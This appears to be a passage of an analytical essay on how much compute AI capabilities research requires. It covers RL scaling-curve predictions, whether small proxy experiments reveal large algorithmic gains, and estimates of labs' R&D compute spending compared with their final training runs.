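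"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" tests its curve-fitting method on two long runs of its final recipe, ScaleRL. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours was used to predict the results up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, the curve was fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and used to predict up to 45,000. Both runs closely followed the predictions.

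These are much shorter extrapolations than in pretraining, where OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from runs with a ten-thousandth of its compute. The predictions also came from the beginning of the same run instead of from smaller models, so a developer has to complete a third to a half of a run to forecast its end. The full study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, so this kind of research still requires a lot of compute.

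### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first tested changes one at a time against a baseline, using about 4,000 GPU-hours per run. The largest reported gain came from calculating the model's last layer at higher precision, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In their setup, some GPUs generate the model's attempts and others calculate the updates, and the two groups compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The higher precision reduced this mismatch. Changing the loss function, the rule that turns rewards into updates, also raised the ceiling substantially. A schedule that kept the GPUs from sitting idle mostly improved efficiency.

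The team then combined the best choices and removed them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. This time, most removals hardly changed the ceiling. Going back to the older loss function, for instance, gave a similar ceiling but lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. Three repeats of the full recipe showed that the fitted ceiling varies by about 0.02 by chance, so smaller differences could be noise.

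The value of a change therefore depends on the rest of the recipe, and it can also depend on the model. In the complete recipe, the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped Llama 4 Scout. A developer who had only the smaller model's results might have dropped the fix.

### Tests from 2026

Khatri and colleagues had mainly measured success on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, so Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, checked whether the curve also works on problems unlike those used in training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted the curve, and continued training to step 350, by which point the run had used nearly twice the compute. The curve predicted results well for mathematics, the main subject of training, and for the average over all benchmarks,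 but much less reliably for coding and planning.

They also compared the saturating curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, a fit that has no ceiling. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the saturating curve predicted. So the saturating curve may fit the early part of a run almost perfectly without showing where the ceiling is, the number a developer most wants when comparing recipes.

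*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found a fairly stable ceiling in one experiment, since leaving out the last 30 percent of the data lowered the estimate by only 1.6 percent. But *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes unstable runs that the curve doesn't fit at all. For those, it uses the best score before the collapse as the ceiling.

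Results may not carry over from one base model to another, either. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

A more encouraging result links reinforcement learning performance to pretraining loss. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess so that the whole process would take little enough compute to repeat. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained models of four of these sizes on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster.

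Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. If it holds more widely, developers could predict pretraining loss with little compute and use the prediction to estimate which base model will do best after reinforcement learning. However, the language-model test compared checkpoints from a single pretraining run, so it doesn't show that loss can rank models trained on different data. Even in chess, the team had enough data to fit a ceiling only for the 20-million-parameter models.

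### A minimum ability for useful experiments

Pretraining experiments can use tiny models because even a tiny model gets a little better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning experiments need a model that can solve at least some of the problems, because a model that never solves one gets no reward to learn from.

In common algorithms such as GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt i gets an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, rᵢ − r̄. The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 too. *POPE* (2026) points out that the update for that problem is then exactly zero, and that larger batches or longer training don't help.

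In the 20-step example, suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each task. At 95 percent accuracy per step, at least one attempt succeeds on 99.9 percent of tasks. At 80 percent accuracy, this falls to 17 percent of tasks, so training is slow but possible. At 60 percent, it falls to about one task in 1,700, so a researcher who used that model to compare two training algorithms would learn almost nothing about either.

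The floor also affects real training sets. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the starting model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 mathematics problems (15 percent), though it may be able to solve some of them with more attempts. Reinforcement learning needs some successes, but rare ones can be enough. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a model's success rate on a planning task from 3.8 percent to 9.9 percent.

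Researchers have found several ways to get a model past the floor:

- Add easier problems. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task that their model never solved. Methods with more detailed rewards or incentives for variety all failed, but mixing in easier versions of the task eventually let the model solve the hard one.
- Give partial credit. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that never wrote a fully correct program first earned rewards for each test its programs passed. Once it occasionally passed them all, the researchers switched to rewarding only complete success, and it went on to solve nearly all the problems.
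- Show worked solutions. *CoScale-RL* (2026) collects more solutions to problems the model can't solve, trains the model to imitate them, and uses reinforcement learning only on problems that have become solvable.

Harder tasks require a more capable model, which limits how small the model in an experiment can be. A researcher who makes the tasks easy enough for a small model, as Shen and colleagues did with chess, can compare algorithms using little compute, but then has to assume that the best one will also be best on harder tasks. A researcher who uses a more capable model instead needs more compute for every attempt, but can save some by starting from an existing model rather than pretraining a new one, and by keeping the run short. The first ablations by Khatri and colleagues took about 4 percent as many GPU-hours as their longest run.

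## Whether the largest algorithmic gains can be found in small runs

Reinforcement learning experiments only work on a model that already has some ability. Some researchers believe that the biggest advances in pretraining, similarly, could not have been found without a great deal of compute. If so, capabilities research is highly compute-intensive, because small experiments would miss the most important ideas.

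The view that the largest algorithmic gains can't be found in small runs often combines the claim that an improvement saves more compute in large runs than in small ones with the claim that researchers can discover or confirm it only in large runs. The first claim can be true without the second. Similarly, someone comparing two savings accounts can read the interest rates from the first month's statements, even though the balances take decades to move far apart.

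### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If an old recipe needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some loss and a new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is 3.

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually assume that an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption in its main estimate and leaves the alternative for future work. Gundlach and colleagues instead treat the factor as a function of compute, f(C), where the new recipe needs compute C/f(C) to perform as well as the old one does with compute C. An improvement is scale-independent if f is constant and scale-dependent if f changes with C.

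Suppose the reducible loss is a₁C^−α₁ under the old recipe and a₂C^−α₂ under the new one. Then

f(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₂) · C^(1 − α₁/α₂).

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every level of compute C. If the new recipe's loss falls faster with compute (α₂ > α₁), the gain grows as C increases.

### Where a decade of gains came from

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out which inventions were responsible.

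The experiments started with a Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and swapped its components for older ones, one at a time. Rescaling the signal before each layer's computation instead of after it gave a 1.87-fold gain. The Adam optimiser gave a 1.67-fold gain over a simpler one, a newer way of representing token positions gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The experiments also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Published estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixtures of experts would raise the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

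Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 instead of 7.9. Similarly, undoing four of the newer components together caused a loss of a factor of 1.33, although the individual tests implied 3.55. The parts of a modern recipe work well together, so an old part performs worse in it than it did with other parts from its time. Ablations that remove one part at a time from a finished recipe can therefore exaggerate each part's contribution.

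The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. Reducible loss fell with training compute C as C^−0.067 for the LSTMs and C^−0.093 for the Transformers. Cutting reducible loss from 3.4 to 2.5 therefore takes about 100 times as much compute for an LSTM but only about 27 times as much for a Transformer, so the Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grows from 7.9 times to 29 times. Replacing the Transformer's newer components with their 2017 versions barely changed its exponent.

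Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, and adopting the balance of parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended gives a further factor of 3.7. All other changes together contribute a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the gains multiply.

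Scale may matter even more than this, because the calculation treats mixtures of experts as a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, cites two papers with larger estimates. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ in size, but in both papers the gain grows with compute.

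### Reading the slope from small models

Tiny experiments therefore provide decent support for the claim that some improvements help more at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured the exponents using models with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. Their final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, as many as Hugging Face used for two of its hundred or so ablations.

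A researcher could have chosen the Transformer over the LSTM without knowing their scaling exponents. When a Transformer reached a reducible loss of 3.4, an LSTM with the same compute would have been about 0.5 worse, a gap nearly twenty times the improvement DeepSeek got from Hyper-Connections. This was already the largest gain Gundlach and colleagues measured, although they warn that scale-dependent improvements may look modest in small runs.

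The size of the gain at large scale is much less certain. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The exponents could change over that range. Even if they don't, small errors in them greatly affect the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent in each direction, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

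They also knew in hindsight which architecture had won, and could copy settings that the field had refined over years. Still, a developer choosing between the two architectures only needed to know that the Transformer was better and improving faster, and small runs were enough to show that.

The change in how developers balance parameters and data is a harder case, because its gain really was invisible at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for it by assuming that the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues is correct and calculating the compute wasted by following the 2020 rule. It gives these values:

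| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the corrected balance |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

A developer who compared the two rules at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have found no difference and might have stopped investigating. But Porian and colleagues recovered the right rule with a corrected ladder that stopped at about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the formula gives a gain of only 6 percent. They succeeded because they measured how the best model size changed with compute, not which rule gave the lower loss. This works only with careful tuning, as the field's 2020 error shows.

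### The case for large experiments

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. It puts the Transformer, mixtures of experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention in the compute-dependent group. In sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. In multi-query attention, all the attention heads share a single record of the earlier tokens. Hugging Face tested a less extreme form of this sharing for SmolLM3.

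The team, from the University of Chicago's XLab, estimated most of the gains from published results: 20 to 50 for the Transformer, 7 to 11 for mixtures of experts and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention. The compute-independent changes had smaller gains, such as 1.7 for rotary position encoding, the newer way of representing token positions. The team then trained models of about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each and measured the gains directly:

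| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A gain below 1 means that the change wasted compute. Both attention changes hurt the smaller model and came close to a gain of 1 in the larger one, as the team expected. But the combined gain of the supposedly compute-independent changes, which should have stayed constant, fell by almost half between the two sizes. With only two sizes and short runs, the experiment can't show where any of these trends leads, but it shows that a trend can be visible between two very small models.

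In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an essay about the same project, Josephson (2025) argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop as well as to validate, and that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. If he is right, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have trouble finding the next Transformer. The paper he co-wrote is more cautious. It classifies an advance by where its main benefits appear, and acknowledges that researchers may often discover compute-dependent advances in small experiments.

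A critic of the essay replied that the Transformer, mixtures of experts and multi-query attention were all discovered in experiments that used roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, about ten million times less compute than current frontier training runs. On this view, researchers need to be able to predict from small runs that an idea will work at scale, even if it doesn't work equally well at both sizes.

Sanderson and colleagues' evidence supports the critic on the Transformer. Their estimate of 20 to 50 comes from the original 2017 translation experiments, in which the smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the larger one 2.3 × 10¹⁹. The gain they describe as dependent on large compute therefore appeared in models trained with far less compute than SmolLM3.

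Multi-query attention is also a weak example for Josephson's argument. It mainly saves memory and time when people use the finished model, and training loss doesn't measure either. In the original 2019 test, it made a small model generate text about 12 times faster. Developers can also calculate the memory saving without training anything, since 32 heads sharing one record need a thirty-second of the memory. The technique became popular later because larger models made memory a more pressing problem.

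Mixtures of experts fit Josephson's argument better. Early versions helped in fairly small models, but modern versions depend on later work to balance the load between experts and spread them over many chips. The critic conceded that researchers probably used more compute to develop the modern versions, and that large single advances may be unusually easy to find early.

The researcher Tom Davidson argues that progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can run experiments near the frontier. Josephson answers that what leading companies now call a small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of modern GPUs, enough to reveal effects that an academic group would miss. That is plausible, but it implies that the compute required is well below frontier scale.

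### What past discoveries cost

The dispute has relied on a few famous examples. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at a broader sample. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pretraining innovations that developers used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. These are some of his estimates:

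| Innovation | Year | Compute for the paper's experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Scaling laws of Hoffmann and colleagues | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Grouped-query attention (heads share records in groups) | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

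About half of the 36 innovations used no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. These include nine that used a negligible amount, many of them ways to do the same calculation faster or spread it over more chips. Researchers can check such methods without training a whole model, although they may need a lot of chips for a short time. Twelve of the other 27 used less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1 percent of the compute in SmolLM3's final training run.

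More recent innovations used much more compute. Excluding the nine, the compute per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used between 6.6 × 10²² and 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a third to twice as much as SmolLM3's final training. If the trend continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which is still 10 to 100 times less than Barnett estimates developers used to train frontier models in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues cite faster growth in the training compute of notable models, a factor of 4.1 a year, so innovation experiments have probably been shrinking relative to the runs they are meant to improve.

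Barnett counts only experiments reported in successful papers, which leaves out failed ideas, unreported early attempts and earlier work that made the innovation possible. Karpathy's coding agent, which ran about 35 experiments for each useful change, gives a rough idea of how much compute failures might add. If the Transformer had required 35 attempts of equal size, the total would have been 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, still less than 1 percent of SmolLM3's final training. For an innovation that used 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the same ratio would give 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about twenty SmolLM3 runs. The true ratio could be very different, but counting failures affects the conclusion much more for recent innovations than for the Transformer.

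The catalogue also leaves out closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose discoveries may have taken larger experiments. Researchers who had plenty of compute may also have used more than they needed. Hoffmann and colleagues used about 300 times as much compute to derive their scaling laws as Porian and colleagues later used for the corrected ladder and tuning that gave them the same rule.

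### Discovery

Public evidence suggests that researchers can discover most of the known large pretraining gains, in both data and architecture, in small runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), researchers combined a model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared benchmark scores. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest dataset gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, while the newest model recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Someone with little compute could therefore have seen much of the field's progress on data. The newer recipes may help more at larger scales, since much of the work on them went into keeping large runs stable and practical.

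But a list of successes can't show whether researchers missed ideas that hurt small models and help large ones. A partial precedent comes from speech recognition, where Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scale but improved more slowly with scale.

The faster such an idea's gain grows with compute, the harder it is to miss. Suppose a new architecture is only half as efficient as the old one at the proxy's size. If its gain grows as C^0.28, the rate implied by the exponents for LSTMs and Transformers, it will match the old one at about 12 times the proxy's compute. A developer who trained a short ladder would notice it catching up. If its gain grows as C^0.04, it will need about 34 million times the proxy's compute, and nobody would notice. But an idea that improves so slowly wouldn't produce a large gain at any scale developers can afford,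 so missing it matters little.

This reasoning fails for methods that have no effect on models below some level of ability. Epoch AI cites reasoning training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward. Both would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. Researchers could have thought of them earlier, but testing them on a series of tiny models would not have shown their value. These methods support Josephson's side better than the Transformer does, although researchers can apply them to an existing model instead of training a new one.

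More compute also makes discoveries easier even when they don't strictly require it, because large runs can replace some of the skill that small ones demand. Forethought observes that at today's scale even a badly built Transformer would beat a good LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage has become so large. A researcher with little compute has to tune both carefully and look for a difference in the slopes of their scaling curves.

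### Validation

Small runs are less reliable for confirming that an idea will work in the target model. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Data filtering may be one of them. Patel and Han suspect that large models can use text that would only hinder a small model, and that strict filtering leaves so little text that developers have to repeat it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, concludes that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, some of the twelvefold gain from data at 10¹⁹ FLOP would disappear in a frontier model.

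Validation can also take as much compute as the original research. In 2022, OpenAI researchers introduced fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text. Barnett estimates that their experiments used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek used another 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to check the method in 2024. Barnett lists this check separately, but his figures for most innovations leave out such follow-up work, which he thinks often takes much more compute than the original research.

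The largest gains have the least need for checking at larger scale. If the Transformer's 7.9-fold gain had shrunk by three quarters at larger scale, it would still have roughly halved the compute required. Most gains are much smaller and can shrink far less before they disappear. Josephson cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that leading companies regularly find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold, and only rarely 10-fold. A 1.2-fold gain that shrinks by a fifth becomes a loss, and the speedups that Wen and colleagues measured for the best new optimisers shrank by about that much between 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters.

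## Compute spent and compute required

Companies have to test many small changes to find the few that still work at larger scale, and they spend most of their research computing on work other than final training. The compute spent is all the computing they use for research. The compute required is the least computing the same researchers could have used to make the same progress in the same time. The safety advantage depends on the compute required, but companies' accounts record only the compute spent.

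The amount of compute a company spends on experiments doesn't show how much it requires, because the company can choose how to use any compute it saves. Suppose a company has 90 units of compute for experiments, and testing an idea at full size takes one unit, so it tests 90 ideas. If proxies cut the compute per test by a factor of 100, the company could test the same 90 ideas with 0.9 units, or it could spend the same 90 units as before and test 9,000. If it tests 9,000, it required only 0.9 units if the extra 8,910 tests found nothing useful, but all 90 if those tests were all essential to its progress.

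### What companies spend

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of research and development compute that three companies used for final training runs, which produced their released models. The estimates were 9.6 percent for OpenAI, 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively over roughly a year.

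MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total spending when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the models each company released, allowing a delay of one quarter between spending and release. They used the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour,

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. On the chips they assumed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 25 percent utilisation takes 1.1 million GPU-hours, or about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. But they considered utilisation of 15 to 35 percent and prices of $1.50 to $3 plausible for pre-training, so the same run could cost anything from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost they could place only between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving the Hailuo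 models out of the final runs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent.

The OpenAI estimate is based on press reports of documents the company showed investors in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. Final runs would be 12 percent of the total without that adjustment and 8 percent with a three-year spread, so the assumption makes little difference.

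Besides experiments, the other 90 percent or so includes generating synthetic data (text written by models for use in training) and training models that the companies never released. Final runs tend to use chips more efficiently, because experiments involve more failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs take 10 percent of spending and reach 30 percent utilisation, while everything else reaches 15 percent, final runs account for 18 percent of the calculations.

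Newer figures come from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, at least $5.93 billion of it on training, research and running its Claude models internally, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The article gives no separate figure for final training runs. Internal use makes such totals harder to interpret, because a model that writes research code is doing a researcher's work, but the spending is counted as compute.

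### What open developers report

Developers who publish their models and methods sometimes publish their compute records too. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face used 115,200 GPU-hours on ablations and 46,080 on debugging and a restart. The main run took the remaining 63 percent of the total, which excludes post-training. The team was building on a recipe that had worked for an earlier model.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the compute used in every training stage of Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Final runs took only 18 percent of the 8.3 million GPU-hours, and the rest went to development, including ablations, tuning and failed runs. Another 4.9 million GPU-hours, counted separately, went to generating synthetic data on a different kind of chip.

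| Olmo 3 stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Development (GPU-hours) | Development per final hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 2.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 39 |
| Imitating example answers | 21,000 | 278,000 | 13 |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 1,900 | 65,000 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,000 | 1,297,000 | 11 |

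Mid-training is a short training stage, after pretraining, on selected data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the final mid-training run took only 4,848 GPU-hours, so Ai2 could repeat it at full size, and the high ratio for this stage doesn't mean that proxies failed. The compute used to develop mid-training and data mixing was enough for about 500 such runs.

Development took about half of the compute for an earlier generation of Olmo models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase since then to the added stages, each with its own settings and data to test.

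The most detailed record comes from Kyutai, a French laboratory that logged 3,534 training runs while building Moshi, a model for spoken conversation. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) found that final runs used less than 4 percent of the project's compute. The share was 15.5 percent for Moshi's text model, a fairly standard component, and 3.9 percent for pretraining the speech model. In total, the text model took 6.5 GPU-hours for each GPU-hour of final training, and pretraining the speech model took about 25.

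López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest that Kyutai had to run more of its experiments at scale because speech lacked established scaling laws. If so, the gap between 25 and 6.5 partly reflects the compute saved by using good proxies. But the speech model was also much more original, so it would have needed more experiments even with good proxies.

The logs also show that Kyutai spent some compute it didn't need to build Moshi. Ablations and safety analyses took 11 percent of the total. Most of these were run after the final model had been trained, partly to support claims in the scientific paper. Failed runs took another 10 percent. Many failed because of bugs or badly chosen settings, though no research project can avoid all such failures.

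### Why spending is so high

SmolLM3 is a clear counterexample to one possible explanation, that proxies save little and developers still have to test most ideas close to full size. Hugging Face's ablations for the model averaged at most 1,152 GPU-hours each, or 0.4 percent of the main run. A hundred full-size runs would have taken 27.6 million GPU-hours, 240 times as much as the ablations did. Hugging Face also notes that Kimi K2's developers ran some of their ablations on a model that uses half a billion parameters for each token, while Kimi K2 uses 32 billion.

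This explanation fits Moshi better. The logged runs exclude the text model, and 13 percent of them used 89 percent of the compute, with 19 runs using 30 percent. The explanation may also fit reinforcement learning, where Khatri and colleagues had to complete a third to a half of a run to predict how it would end.

Another explanation is that proxies save a lot of compute and companies use the savings to run more experiments. Spending would then follow the company's budget more closely than the size of its target run. OpenAI's spending is consistent with this. Epoch AI reports that the company's research and development compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, although the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. However, OpenAI was also putting more effort into post-training, which may have needed larger experiments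 and contributed to the increase.

SmolLM3 also fits the reinvestment explanation. Hugging Face would never have paid for a hundred full-size runs, so without proxies it would have tested a handful of ideas and probably built a worse model. The proxies mostly let it run more experiments, and they saved money only relative to a hypothetical project that ran every experiment at full size.

Compute may also be cheap compared with researchers' time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, which would buy 175,000 GPU-hours at $2 each. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), which studies how architecture affects a model's ability to handle long texts, used about 170,000 GPU-hours to train 26 models. Hugging Face's standard ablation would cost about $580, or roughly three hours of such a researcher's pay,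 so running it would be cheaper than having the researcher spend a day working out the answer on paper.

If this were the main reason for high spending, a company could cut its compute substantially by having researchers plan more carefully. But the total compute bill is too large for companies to neglect. According to Epoch AI's figures for part of 2025, MiniMax spent about three times as much on research and development compute as on all its staff, and Z.ai spent about 2.5 times as much.

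Companies that pay researchers less should rely more on people and less on compute. Epoch estimates that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000, about half as much as their American counterparts after adjusting for living costs. If pay at MiniMax and Z.ai is similarly low, they should spend less on compute, relative to other expenses, than Anthropic does. For each dollar of expenses other than compute, MiniMax spent $1.06 on research and development compute, Z.ai $1.53 and Anthropic $1.41. These figures show no sign of the expected pattern, but they are weak evidence because they cover only three companies and the expense categories are broad.

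For language-model pretraining, reinvestment looks like the best explanation for the compute spent, with some carelessness about experiments that use little compute also contributing. For newer kinds of training, where proxies are poor, the need for large experiments probably explains more of it.

### Developers with a tenth of the compute

The progress of developers with much less compute provides a further test. If proxies save little compute, these developers should struggle to improve their own recipes. If the leaders use the compute they save to run extra experiments, a smaller developer should have to skip the less promising ones and progress somewhat more slowly. If the leaders mainly use compute to save researchers' time, a careful developer should be able to keep up with far fewer chips.

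Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch. Yet Epoch found that, as of April 2026, the gap in capabilities between Chinese and American models had not changed much. Smaller companies can learn from the leaders, so their progress doesn't have to come entirely from their own research. These findings therefore don't establish that the leaders could manage with far less compute.

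Smaller companies can train on a leading model's answers, which people in the field loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch estimates could amount to about 100 billion tokens. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If distillation were worth a factor of four, a company that fully matched the leaders with a tenth of the compute would need only another factor of 2.5 from copied ideas and more efficient research. The smaller companies haven't fully matched the leaders, so the factor left to explain is even smaller.

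Copying ideas also saves experiments, because a developer who knows that something works can skip many dead ends. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, in some cases with several times less training compute. Something similar happened earlier in biology with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design came fairly close to its performance, scoring about 80 percent on one measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90. Epoch doubts that copying closes a tenfold gap, because the leaders can copy smaller companies too and a copied idea still takes months to build into a new model.

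If copying removed most of the need for experiments, companies that follow the leaders would spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax's 22.6 percent fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3 percent is close to OpenAI's share. The gap between MiniMax and OpenAI also nearly disappears when MiniMax's video models are excluded, though this understates MiniMax's share because the research behind those models stays in the total. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax and Z.ai still use far more compute on other research than on final runs, so knowing what the leaders have achieved hasn't made experiments unnecessary.

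A steady gap is therefore weak evidence of how much compute the leaders need. A company that copies each advance a few months later will improve at the leaders' pace, however inefficient its own research is, so its spending is better evidence of how much compute copying requires than of how much the original research requires.

Original ideas are a better test. DeepSeek, with far less compute than the leading American companies, developed the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO and a memory-saving form of attention that Kimi K2 also uses. So useful discoveries don't require the most compute. Epoch replies that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, but concedes that these may not have needed much compute to discover. Barnett's estimate for the Transformer supports that concession. But no developer has shown that it can match all of the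 leaders' improvements with a tenth of their compute and without their help.

### Counting the savings once

Companies already use proxy experiments, which can reduce the compute needed for a test by a factor of hundreds, so their current spending reflects those savings. The savings therefore don't support the objection that capabilities research requires much less compute than companies spend on it.

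Suppose a year's progress depends on n experiments that would each take c units of compute at full size, and proxies reduce the compute per experiment by a factor of s. The company then uses nc/s units. That figure already includes the saving from proxies, so dividing it by s again would count the saving twice.

OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion outside final runs in 2024. If all of it went to experiments, and proxies made each one 100 times cheaper, the same experiments would have cost $450 billion at full size. The $4.5 billion already includes the saving from proxies, so dividing it by 100 to get $45 million would count that saving twice. The same applies to the extrapolation factor, which is the factor by which being able to trust small runs increases the number of informative experiments a budget allows. Companies' current spending already reflects the benefit of this factor, whatever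 its value is today.

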